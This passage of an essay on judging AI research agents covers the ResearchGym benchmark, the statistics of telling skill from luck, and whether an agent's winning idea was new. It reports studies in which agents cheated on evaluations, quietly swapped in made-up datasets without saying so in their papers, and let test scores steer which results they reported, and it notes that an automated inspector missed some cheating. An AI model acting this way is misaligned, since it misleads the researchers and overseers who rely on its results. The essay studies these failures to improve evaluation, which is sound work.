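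A pass from the inspector would not prove that a score is real either. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that it may have missed some cheating. It labelled none of the Claude Code runs suspicious, even though the paper describes two cases of cheating by Claude Code. It may have marked those runs for review instead, or they may not have been among the seven. The inspector is cheap, though, at about 73 cents per run in the main scaffold.

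### When the agent writes its own report

ResearchGym limits what an agent can misreport, because the researchers choose the datasets and a script calculates the score. Other systems choose their own data, run their own tests and write a paper about the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two of them, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist.

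The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen before. A hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, and the system has to train a classifier to predict which sequences pass. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they could set traps.

One trap gave the systems test data in which 20% or 30% of the labels were wrong. A classifier can't legitimately score much above 80% or 70% on such data, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy three times and 97.48% once. Luo and colleagues looked for evidence that it had trained on the test data and found none. Instead, the system had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and it did not always mention this in its paper. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. In one case, there was a harmless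 reason in its logs, that a made-up dataset would make testing faster, but readers of the finished paper would not have known.

Another trap tested how the systems decide which experiment to report. Researchers should choose using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. This should not have affected the choice, but the share of trials in which The AI Scientist chose that experiment fell from 82% to 31.5%. It chose the one with the worst training and validation results in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less strongly.

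The agent in the winning ResearchGym run had a similar opportunity, because it used the grader's scores to plan each new attempt and the same grader produced the final result. Part of the 0.589 could therefore come from picking a variant that happened to do well on PAM.

Luo and colleagues also looked for selective reporting, but saw no sign that either system deliberately reported only the more flattering of two metrics. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which metric the instructions mentioned first. Some press coverage has been harsher than the preprint. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, drawing on a *Science* report about a conference talk by Shah, reports him as saying that the systems "fabricated results" when experiments went badly. The preprint documents made-up datasets and missing disclosures, which are serious, but it does not show that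 the systems invented results without running an experiment.

The developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped create Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that they were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems already come with warnings that they need human oversight. Jeff Clune, whose AI Scientist was the other system in the study, said that his team does not advise publishing the system's output as it stands.

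Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model could find these faults. They had it examine 200 projects for each of four types of fault, and half of the projects contained the fault. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so a person would have to check the projects it flags. Reading an agent's paper, however carefully, isn't enough to show that its result is sound.

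### Deciding how to count cheating

After we find cheating, we still have to decide what to do with the affected runs, and that decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

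R&D World reports the three answers that METR obtained:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate of Sol's ability is about 24 times the lowest, based on the same attempts, depending on how cheating is counted. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Under that rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the most generous rule, Sol could handle tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

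Each of the three treatments has a flaw. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer. As a result, the confidence interval was extremely wide, from 13 hours to 11,400. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measure of what Sol can do.

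For a claim about research capability, counting cheating as failure is the best default, because a laboratory can't use a result that an agent got by cheating. But evaluators should choose the rule before they see the scores, and they should publish the number of affected runs so that readers can apply a different rule. Under this default, ResearchGym's improvement rate would be one in fifteen if its one successful run involved no cheating, and zero if it did.

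### A checklist, cheapest first

The early steps take minutes and need only the published paper. The middle ones need the agent's files, and the last ones need computing time. If a result fails an early step, the later ones are usually unnecessary.

1. Put the baseline on the same scale as the agent. If the baseline's score is higher, the agent has not improved on anything.
2. Write down each metric separately and recalculate the headline figure. Look for a gain on one metric that hides a loss on another.
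3. Count the datasets and folds behind the score, and find out why any are missing.
4. List everything the agent changed besides its method, including pre-trained models, classifiers, training data and any settings that differ between metrics.
5. Ask how the evaluators treated runs that cheated, and recalculate the result under a different rule.
6. Compare the grader and the test data with the original files, then trace every reported number to the log entry that produced it.
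7. Have a language model audit the complete logs and code. Read the records of the successful run yourself, whatever the verdict.
8. Run the agent's final code again in an empty workspace, and run the baseline with the same models and classifiers.
9. Score one fixed version of the method on data that the agent never used, with the same settings for every metric.

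## Telling skill from luck with few runs

A score can pass all those checks and still be lucky. Rerunning the winning code and getting 0.589 again confirms that the method works on PAM, but it doesn't show whether the agent would find such a method again. The score could be lucky because the measurement came out high by chance, because the agent tried many variants and kept the one that happened to score best, or because it had a good idea that it would rarely have again.

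### Noise in the score

The paper reports that, under average substitution, the agent scored 0.589 ± 0.036 and the reference solution scored 0.463. The agent's lead of 0.126 is 3.5 times the ± value, but the strength of this evidence depends on what the ± represents.

The grader tests a method on five different splits of the data, which gives five scores. Their standard deviation is how far a single score typically lies from the average of the five. The standard error is smaller. It equals the standard deviation divided by √5, and it estimates how far the average itself might be off. The human methods' published scores come with standard errors, but Garikaparthi and colleagues do not state which of the two they report for the agent. The table gives the agent's lead in standard errors under both readings, allowing for the uncertainty in the human scores as well:

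| Agent's lead | If ± is a standard error | If ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Over the reference solution, average substitution | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Over the reference solution, both substitutions combined | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Over the baseline, both substitutions combined | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Statisticians usually take a difference seriously at about two standard errors, and the threshold should be a little higher here because there are only five splits. The win under average substitution is therefore probably not noise, but the overall win over the experts, the 1.07, could be noise. These figures treat the errors as independent. Comparing the methods split by split would be better, and anyone with the run's files and the reference code could do it.

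On either reading, the ± describes how one finished method scores on different splits of the data, not how much the score would change if the agent started again. The standard deviation of the score across the three runs on this task was 0.21 to 0.28, depending on which of the paper's figures we use. Starting over changed the score about six to eight times as much as changing the data split did.

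Agents also vary on shorter and better-defined work. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. An agent's benchmark score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted for each task. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next token. The researchers warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

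### The best of many tries

When we pick the highest of several scores, we tend to pick one that was lucky. Suppose that n tries are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The expected value of the best score, in standard deviations above the average, is

E(best of n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of scores below x. The formula adds up the ways for one try to score x while the other n − 1 score less.

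| Number of equal tries | 1 | 3 | 13 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above average | 0 | 0.85 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 2.51 |

In the winning run, the agent made 13 attempts and could call the grader after each one. If all 13 methods had been equally good, with noise of 0.036 in each score, the best would have looked about 0.060 better than it was (1.67 × 0.036). That is nearly half of the lead over the reference solution under average substitution. On the combined score, picking the best of 13 would add about 0.07, the entire lead.

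This is a worst case, because the 13 attempts were far from equally good. The ten gradings listed before the final one averaged 0.129 under average substitution, and the highest was 0.231, well below the final score of 0.589. The agent may have compared more variants during the last 71 minutes without calling the official grader, but even the best of 100 equally good variants would gain only about 0.09 from noise of this size. Picking the best variant within the run may therefore have inflated the final score, but can't account for most of it.

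Selection among runs is harder to rule out as an explanation. The winning run was the best of three on its task and scored 0.94 standard deviations above their average. If the three runs had the same underlying quality, the best would typically score about that far above the average by chance. The three scores are therefore no evidence that the winner was more than the top of a very wide range.

This is also why best@3 makes erratic agents look better than they are. If two agents both average 0.50, but one has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other 0.25, the best of three runs would average about 0.54 for the steady agent and 0.71 for the erratic one. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, reports that many of its weaker models varied a lot between trials and that best@3 alone made them seem stronger than they were. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026),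 a guide to testing coding agents, warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results.

Scoring one fixed method on unused data removes the effect of selection within a run, but the new data should differ from the old in the ways that matter. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents tuned a program on data from 2006. On other data from 2006, the 446 runs that followed the rules improved on the starting code by 0.0280 on average, and none did worse. On data from 2007, the average gain was only 0.0092, and 33 runs did worse than the starting code. About two thirds of the gain was therefore specific to 2006, which could not be seen by testing only on data from that year. The equivalent test for the winning ResearchGym method would use activity data from different people and sensors, as well as new splits of PAM.

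### Hitting on a good idea

Rerunning the code and testing it on new data are both ways of checking the method. They can't tell us how often the agent would find it, just as checking a winning lottery ticket again can't tell us how often its owner wins. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts it in five words: ["One run is one draw."]

To tell skill from luck, we need fresh runs, in which the agent starts from the original repository with no memory of earlier runs. ResearchGym has three such runs on time-series explanation. All three agents came up with some version of the margin idea, but only one won. So finding the idea was not luck. If luck decided the result, it was in the details that differed between the runs.

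A good explanation of why the agent's method works would give us some reason to expect another success, but the available explanation is doubtful. Garikaparthi and colleagues suggest that the agent gained by setting negative importance scores to zero. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), the paper behind the reference solution, reports a test that is evidence against this. On a set of hospital records, Integrated Gradients scored 0.342 when readings were ranked by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. It scored only 0.248 when the ranking kept the signs and so put positive readings first, much as the agent's method does. The test used different data and a different classifier, so it does not refute the explanation, but it makes the agent's high score more puzzling.

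The paper also compares the winning run with six failed attempts on the same task. These don't establish a success rate of one in seven, because they appear to include runs with a hint about the experts' method, runs with a tool for parallel jobs, and runs by other companies' agents. Only the two other ordinary runs help estimate how often this agent succeeds under these conditions.

### What one success in fifteen allows

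An exact binomial interval shows which success rates are compatible with a count. It is the set of rates that would not make the observed result too surprising in either direction. For one success in 15 runs, the lowest such rate, p₁, is the one at which we would see one or more successes only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p₁)¹⁵ = 0.025

The highest, p₂, is the one at which we would see one or none only 2.5% of the time:

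(1 − p₂)¹⁵ + 15p₂(1 − p₂)¹⁴ = 0.025

Solving these gives a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 32%. The same method works for the individual tasks:

| Result | Success rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 1 of 15, all five tasks | 0.2% to 32% |
| 1 of 3, time-series explanation | 1% to 91% |
| 0 of 12, the other four tasks together | 0% to 26% |
| 0 of 3, any one of the other tasks | 0% to 71% |

At the bottom of the first range, a laboratory would need hundreds of runs for each success. At the top, it would need about three. An agent that succeeded in just 2% of its runs would still have about a one in four chance of at least one success in 15:

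1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

If four research teams each tested such an agent this way, there would be a 70% chance that at least one had a success to report.

Even these wide intervals overstate how much the pooled results show, because they assume that every run has the same chance of success, which probably isn't true across different tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds a third of the time on time-series explanation and never on anything else. Its average rate is then 1 in 15, the same as if it succeeded once in 15 runs on every task. The chance of seeing exactly one success is 44% in the first case and 38% in the second, so the results barely distinguish a narrow skill from a weak general one, a difference that would matter a lot to a laboratory with a time-series problem.

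Pooling also hides how few tasks there are. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) keeps a separate success rate for each test item and then averages them. If there are M items with n runs each, the part of the uncertainty that comes from chance within the items has a variance proportional to

1 ÷ (M × n)

More runs reduce this part of the uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about whether the tasks represent the wider field. ResearchGym has five tasks that its builders chose by hand, so even a thousand runs on each would measure performance on those five tasks, not on machine-learning research in general.

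It is still normal to run each task only a few times. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), published six months after ResearchGym, tested seven newer models on 36 research and engineering tasks, again with three runs per model on each task (756 runs in total). That is enough to compare averages over many tasks. But when a model succeeds in one of three runs on a particular task, the interval for its success rate on that task is still 1% to 91%.

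### Succeeding once or every time

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits someone who can afford several tries. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain no success. For someone who needs the agent to work every time, the corresponding estimate is the share of groups in which all k runs succeed:

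C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

With one success in three runs on time-series explanation, the estimates are 1/3 for pass@1, 2/3 for pass@2 and 1 for pass@3. The pass@3 estimate is 1 only because one of these three runs succeeded, and three more runs could all fail. This is why n, the number of runs, should be much larger than k. The same runs give an estimate of zero for the chance that two runs both succeed, which is no more trustworthy.

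*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse mistake, in which some evaluations set n to the number of software tests applied to a single piece of work, although n should be the number of independent runs. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, even though both passed 40%. Counting the 13 attempts inside ResearchGym's winning run as 13 runs would be the same kind of mistake, because they all came from one session and each built on those before it.

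*ORAgentBench* (2026) shows how far the two measures can differ. It tested a DeepSeek model three times on each of 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The last two columns give my calculation of what would happen if every task of the same difficulty had the same success rate:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Expected at least once | Expected all three times |
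|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 | 26 | 1 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 0.1 |

On the easy and medium tasks, the agent solved some tasks every time and others never. On the hard tasks, its successes were spread across tasks almost as widely as they would be by chance. It solved 11 hard tasks at least once, but for most of those we could not say that it would solve the same task again. The ResearchGym success looks more like these hard-task successes than the consistent ones on easier tasks.

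### Weighing rare skill against a fluke

We can compare the two explanations more directly with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds of one explanation over the other by how many times more likely it makes the evidence. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

Let "rare skill" mean that the agent succeeds in a third of its runs on one of the five tasks and never on the others. Let "fluke" mean that it succeeds in 2% of its runs on any task. The chance of exactly one success in 15 runs is then

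Rare skill: 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.44

Fluke: 15 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.23

The result is about twice as likely under rare skill as under luck. Someone who gave rare skill a 20% chance beforehand should now give it about 33%, and someone who gave it 50% should now give it about 66%. The success is evidence for skill, but not enough to make a sceptic and an optimist agree.

Choosing which runs to count after seeing the results can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If we count only the three runs on time-series explanation, the chance of one success by fluke drops to 0.058, and the evidence appears to favour skill by nearly eight to one. That would be right if someone had named the task in advance. But we picked it because the success happened there, and a fluke could have happened on any of the five tasks.

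The answer also depends heavily on the fluke rate, which is how often familiar variations alone would beat this baseline, and which someone could measure. If the rate is 0.5%, the evidence favours skill by about six to one. If it is 5%, the evidence barely favours skill, at 1.2 to one.

### The missing test

The obvious experiment is to run the same agent on time-series explanation ten more times. If its true success rate were one in three, all ten runs would fail only about 2% of the time:

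(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

The next table gives the chance of each result under the two illustrative explanations. The last column starts from the 33% that our sceptic reached after the original success.

| Successes in 10 fresh runs | Chance under rare skill | Chance under fluke | Sceptic's belief in rare skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 81.7% | 1% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 1.5% | 86% |
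| 3 | 26.0% | 0.08% | 99% |

A sensible rule is to accept the skill if at least two of the ten runs succeed. An agent with a one in three success rate would pass about 90% of the time, and one with a 2% rate would pass less than 2% of the time. A single further success would count slightly against the skill, because we would expect about three from an agent that succeeds a third of the time.

Ten runs would be too few to detect a weaker skill. An agent that succeeds in one run in ten would pass this test only about a quarter of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it succeed even once would take 29 runs. This is why Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which means deciding before starting how small an effect we want to detect and calculating how many runs that requires. Comparing two agents can take far more runs. On the 2007 data in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the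 advantage of a larger model was 0.44 of the standard deviation between runs, and the study estimates that detecting it reliably would take about 82 runs of each model.

The researchers should fix several things before the first run:

- The model version, scaffold, time limit and budget should match the original.
- A success should mean beating the baseline on the combined primary score, using a final test on data that the agent could not grade itself against.
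- Crashed runs and runs that cheated should count as failures.
- The number of runs should be ten whatever happens. A team that stops at its first success will always have one to report.
- The original winning run should not count towards the ten, because it is the reason for doing the test.

The researchers also need to measure how often luck alone produces a success. A script could combine familiar options at random, such as smoothing, noisy copies and different classifiers, and keep the best of 13 gradings, as the agent could. The script needs no language model, so the researchers could run it many times. If the agent succeeded in three of ten runs and the script in none of 50, a difference that large in the agent's favour would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

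Ten new runs on this task would cost roughly $300, plus the cost of the script, and could show whether the most striking result in the paper happens again. The original runs cost $5.50 each in calls to the model, so the calls for ten runs would cost about $55. The runs would also take at most 120 hours on one graphics processor, or about $240 at the hourly price implied by Garikaparthi and colleagues' estimate for the full benchmark.

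### The experts' result was a selected success too

It may be unfair to ask for repeated success from an agent when nobody asks it of the experts. The reference solution is the best of an unknown number of human tries, but we compare it with an agent's average. We see the method that Jang, Kim and Yang published, but not the ideas they may have tried and abandoned. Reviewers then singled out their paper for recognition that, according to Garikaparthi and colleagues, conferences of this kind give to the top 1–5% of submissions. Finally, the benchmark's builders chose papers with a visible gain over the baseline.

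The experts also had the advantage of designing the test. Jang and colleagues introduced CPD in the same paper as their method, after arguing that the existing measures were misleading. Their argument is good, but the agent had to accept the measure it was given. On PAM, the experts' lead over Integrated Gradients is only 0.015 under average substitution, about one standard error, and 0.029 under zero substitution, less than one standard error. From PAM alone, we could not rule out that the experts were lucky too.

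But there is more evidence for the experts' method. It beat Integrated Gradients on all six real-world datasets in their main comparison, under both substitutions, although some of the margins were tiny. The agent's winning method has a result on only one dataset. Having results on six datasets makes it less likely that the experts' method is a fluke of the data, but it doesn't show how often the experts have good ideas. We could judge that from their other publications. An agent has no comparable career, so we need fresh runs instead.

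The objection is strongest as an argument for testing people under the same conditions, since nobody knows how often experts would fail. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on other AI research tasks, agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts when time was short and worse when it was long. If experts also succeeded in one run out of fifteen, it would be wrong to call the agent unreliable by human standards. But that result would not show that the agent's success came from skill. Each success rate could still be anywhere between 0.2% and 32%, and narrowing that range would take more runs.

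## Checking that the idea is new and the agent's own

If the agent succeeded again in several fresh runs, that would show it can reliably beat this baseline, but not that it had discovered anything. It might be applying an idea that someone published years ago, or finishing a job whose hardest part people had already done. To find out, we need to know how the winning method works, what earlier work it resembles, and what the agent had to work with when it started.

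### What the agent changed

The agent built on Integrated Gradients (IG), the baseline, which turns a neutral series gradually into the real one and measures how strongly the classifier responds to each reading along the way. Imagine a very simple classifier with two readings, a for the amount of movement and b for the gentleness of the pace. It gives each activity a score:

Walking = 3a + b

Running = 3a − b

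If both readings equal 1, walking wins 4 to 2. IG divides the winning score between the readings, so a gets 3 and b gets 1. But movement counts equally towards both activities, so it can't be why the classifier chose walking over running.

The agent's most distinctive change deals with this problem. It applied IG to the margin between the top two classes:

Margin = (3a + b) − (3a − b) = 2b

Now a gets 0 and b gets 2, which is a better explanation of the choice.

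The margin is a smaller departure from the baseline than it looks, though. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and Jang and colleagues define IG for the probability of the chosen class, not its raw score. If zₖ is the score for class k and pₖ is its probability, the probability of the chosen class c responds to reading i like this:

∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c × Σₖ pₖ × (∂z_c/∂xᵢ − ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ)

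The part in brackets is the reading's effect on the margin between c and k. So IG on the probability already combines the margins against all the other classes, and in the example it also assigns zero to a. The agent's version uses only the margin against the closest rival. It has an advantage when the classifier is almost certain, because the probability then barely changes while the margin can still change.

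Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the remaining steps in an appendix. The agent calculated the importance scores eight times, adding a little random noise to the series each time, so that a quirk in the classifier's response to one exact input would matter less. It used a variant of this technique called SmoothGrad-squared, which squares the scores before averaging them:

Sₜ = (1/8) × Σⱼ IGₜ(x + εⱼ)²

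Here t is the time of the reading and εⱼ is the noise in the jth copy, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The agent then replaced each score with the average over five consecutive time steps, which favours stretches of important readings over isolated ones. Finally, it set negative scores to zero, to keep only the readings that support the classifier's choice.

If the code matches this description, the last step did nothing, because an average of squares can't be negative and so there were no negative values to set to zero. The agent called its method "directional", but squaring the readings would have erased the difference between those that support the choice and those that count against it.

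This would also explain why discarding negative scores seemed to help the agent when a similar step hurt IG on hospital records. With squared scores, the agent's method would have ranked readings only by the size of their effect, which worked better in that test. Anyone with the run's files could check this by deleting the last step and grading the method again. If the grade doesn't change, discarding negative scores can't explain the method's success.

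### How the experts' method differs

TIMING, the reference solution, changes the path that IG takes from the neutral series to the real one. Ordinary IG scales all the readings up together, which Jang and colleagues criticize for two reasons. The readings always keep the same proportions to one another, so IG never tests how the classifier responds when a pattern over time is broken. Also, a series at a tenth of its normal strength may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, in which case the classifier's responses to it may not mean much.

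TIMING therefore picks random stretches of the series, scales only those, and leaves everything else at its real value. The importance of a reading at time t is an average over random choices of stretches that include t:

TIMINGₜ(x) = E[ xₜ × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃(α))/∂xₜ dα ]

where E is the average, f is the probability of the chosen class, and x̃(α) is the series with the chosen stretches multiplied by α. To save computing time, TIMING draws new stretches at each step along the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for every choice.

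The two methods have little in common beyond IG. TIMING accounts for time while calculating the scores, whereas the agent smoothed them afterwards. The agent's approach is simpler, but its scores are less useful as explanations. IG's scores add up to the total change in the classifier's output, so each one is a share of that change, but this is no longer true once they are squared. Smoothing can also make a reading that doesn't affect the output look important because its neighbours do.

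The agent also beat TIMING on PAM, a dataset where TIMING's main idea adds little. TIMING improves on IG there by only 3% under average substitution and 5% under zero substitution, compared with 66% and 110% on Boiler, another dataset in the task. The winning run has no result on Boiler, and an agent could outscore TIMING on PAM without having an idea as good.

### Invention, recombination or rediscovery

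An idea can be new because it has no close precedent, which makes it an invention, or because it combines familiar parts in a new way. If someone had already published it and the inventor did not know, it is a rediscovery.

Garikaparthi and colleagues searched the literature for the margin idea and found that it belongs to a family of methods called contrastive attribution, which explain why a classifier chose one class instead of another. They cite a 2022 NeurIPS paper by Wang and Wang that proposed comparing a class with the average of its rivals ("mean contrast") or with the strongest rival ("max contrast", which is the same as the agent's margin).

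Garikaparthi and colleagues also found two similar methods from 2025, Contrastive Integrated Gradients and DiffGradCAM. They call the agent's result "convergent discovery" because both methods appeared after GPT-5's training data ends. They date both to late 2025, although DiffGradCAM came out in June. The agent could not have learned from these two papers, but Wang and Wang's paper had been public for nearly two years when the training data ends, so the model may well have learned the idea there. Garikaparthi and colleagues stress that the agent did no web searches during the run, but a model doesn't need to search for something it learned in training. We can't tell whether it remembered the idea or worked it out again, but the idea was not new in either case.

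The other parts are even older or more common. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies, dates from 2017, and moving averages are a standard tool for time series. Jang and colleagues themselves discuss setting IG's negative scores to zero, and compare this step to GradCAM, a widely used method for explaining image classifiers. They warn that this simple trick can get misleadingly good results under older measures.

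The researchers' remaining claim is that this specific combination does not appear in earlier work. That is probably true, but this kind of novelty is easy to achieve. A method with four choices and five familiar options for each has 625 possible combinations, and nobody will have published most of them. The result is best described as a recombination. The method behind the winning score of 0.589 was an even more modest one, because it applied IG to the ordinary class probability, without the margin.

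Plenty of good human papers are recombinations too. TIMING, which reviewers singled out, combines IG with random masking. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) measures the novelty of ordinary scientific papers by unusual combinations of existing knowledge and by new phrases. Almost 22% of papers that used AI were in the top tenth for new combinations, compared with under 10% of other papers, but the papers that used AI were slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase. Humans wrote these papers, so the results are not direct evidence about agents, but they do show that one kind of novelty can be common in a group of papers without the other being common.

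If recombining existing ideas is enough for people, it should be enough for an agent. The experts' paper is stronger mainly because Jang and colleagues identified what was wrong with IG on time series, designed a change to fix it, and proved that their method keeps some of IG's useful mathematical properties. The agent gave a good argument for the margin, but no comparable argument for why the whole combination should work.

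### Whether the agent had seen the answer

An agent could also have copied the reference solution, either from its training data or from the web. OpenAI gives GPT-5's training cutoff as 30 September 2024. The table compares it with the date on which each withheld paper first appeared:

| Task | Paper first appeared | Days after the cutoff | Blocked web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal retrieval | 21 October 2024 | 21 | 33 |
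| Replay buffers | 23 October 2024 | 23 | 33 |
| Continual learning | 22 January 2025 | 114 | 34 |
| Time-series explanation | 5 June 2025 | 248 | 31 |
| Materials tokenization | 9 June 2025 | 252 | 29 |

TIMING appeared more than eight months after the cutoff, so GPT-5 almost certainly did not learn it in training. Two of the other papers appeared close enough to the cutoff that GPT-5 may have learned their ideas from earlier talks or drafts, which researchers often share in the weeks before a paper comes out. A newer model with training data from mid-2025 or later may have been trained on all five.

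The paper gives two cutoff dates for web searches, October and 31 December 2024. The December date is more likely to be right, because the appendix on tools quotes it as the actual setting. Either date excludes TIMING. But the December cutoff would let through search results about the two papers from October 2024, leaving only the list of blocked addresses to stop them. Such a list can cover a paper, its code and the known copies, but not every blog post or newsletter that describes the idea.

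The filter also applied only to the search tool. Agents had a command line with internet access, and Garikaparthi and colleagues gave them a key to Semantic Scholar, a database from which they could download papers. Anyone auditing the winning run should therefore check for downloads as well as searches.

The best evidence that the agent didn't copy TIMING is its method. TIMING's central idea is to scale some stretches of the series and keep the others, and nothing in the agent's method resembles this. If the agent had found the paper, we would expect to see the idea in its code, especially since another agent built a version of it when the researchers described it.

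But these checks only rule out TIMING as the source of the agent's idea. They don't show that the idea was original, because the agent used ideas from other papers that were never blocked. To judge originality, we also have to search the literature for the agent's method, as the researchers did.

### What people supplied

Even an original method may owe much of its success to whoever set the problem. The task description for time-series explanation gave the agent data, a score to beat, and an opening that closely follows the abstract of the TIMING paper. The opening stated that existing methods focus on how much each reading matters and overlook the direction of its effect, that existing measures let opposite effects cancel out, and that the goal was a "directionally-aware" explanation.

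These were some of the experts' main insights. All three agents then proposed methods with "directional" in their names or descriptions, which is less impressive because the word was in their instructions.

Jang and colleagues also discovered that IG, an old method, outperforms many newer ones when the measure does not let opposite effects cancel. The agent didn't have to find this out, because the table of baselines in its instructions showed IG with the best scores on PAM.

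| Part of the project | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The question and the diagnosis of what earlier methods get wrong | Jang and colleagues, through the task description |
| The measure, CPD | Jang and colleagues |
| The datasets, data splits and grading script | Jang and colleagues, adapted by the benchmark's builders |
| IG, and the evidence that it was the best starting point | Earlier researchers and Jang and colleagues |
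| A working software environment | The benchmark's builders |
| The choice of margin, noise, smoothing and clamping | The agent, from published techniques |
| The settings, the code and the order of the experiments | The agent |
| The search for earlier work on the idea | Garikaparthi and colleagues, after the run |

The agent still did a substantial part of the work. It had to choose the changes, make them work together, train the classifiers and keep going through hours of poor scores. Many doctoral students also begin with a question, a dataset and a baseline from their supervisor, but we would not usually credit them with finding the problem. *ResearchGym*'s claim about "research capability" should likewise exclude finding problems.

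### One idea per task

We would expect an inventive agent to try different ideas each time it starts the same task afresh. Garikaparthi and colleagues compared the methods from separate runs and found that most methods for a given task were variations on one approach under different names.

Continual learning is the clearest case. The methods had names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA, but they all used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train a small add-on instead of the whole model, and penalised changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier classes. The researchers found this combination in every one of the more than 20 runs they checked on this task. None of the three main runs produced the experts' idea, which is to separate the direction of each update from its size and freeze the old directions.

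The other tasks followed the same pattern:

- In cross-modal retrieval, every method adapted the search engine by making its predictions more confident.
- In time-series explanation, four of the five methods were versions of IG.
- In materials tokenization, all three methods protected chemical names with pattern-matching rules.
- In replay buffers, four of the five methods gave priority to experiences at "critical decision boundaries".

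Part of the similarity between the agents' methods may come from the task descriptions rather than from the model's limited originality. Garikaparthi and colleagues find the similarity striking because, in their view, the descriptions leave the solution open, but two descriptions suggest part of it. The continual-learning description includes a hint to use "LoRA based or inspired techniques". The replay-buffer description gives "critical decision boundaries" as an example of useful experiences, and the agents' methods share that phrase.

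The instructions can't explain all of the convergence. The continual-learning hint does not mention penalising changes to important parts of the network, yet every agent did this. The researchers also report that agents rarely followed the advice to search the literature for inspiration and often settled early on an approach suggested by the baseline code. To separate these causes, someone could remove the suggestive phrases, run the agents again and count the distinct ideas. People given the same description might also converge, so the test should include human researchers.

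In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. In development runs, small changes to the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research it did. AI reviewers gave the finished papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so their verdicts are only suggestive.

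All three ordinary runs on time-series explanation arrived at the margin idea, so it seems to be what GPT-5 tends to propose when given this description and code that uses IG. The winning run's idea therefore looks more like an obvious next step than a rare insight.

### How new model ideas are in general

Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran a blind study with a far larger sample, in which experts rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from other experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model used retrieved papers to generate 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and the system then removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts therefore rated the model's best ideas out of thousands. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that early studies often found such ideas less feasible or less well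 grounded than human ones.

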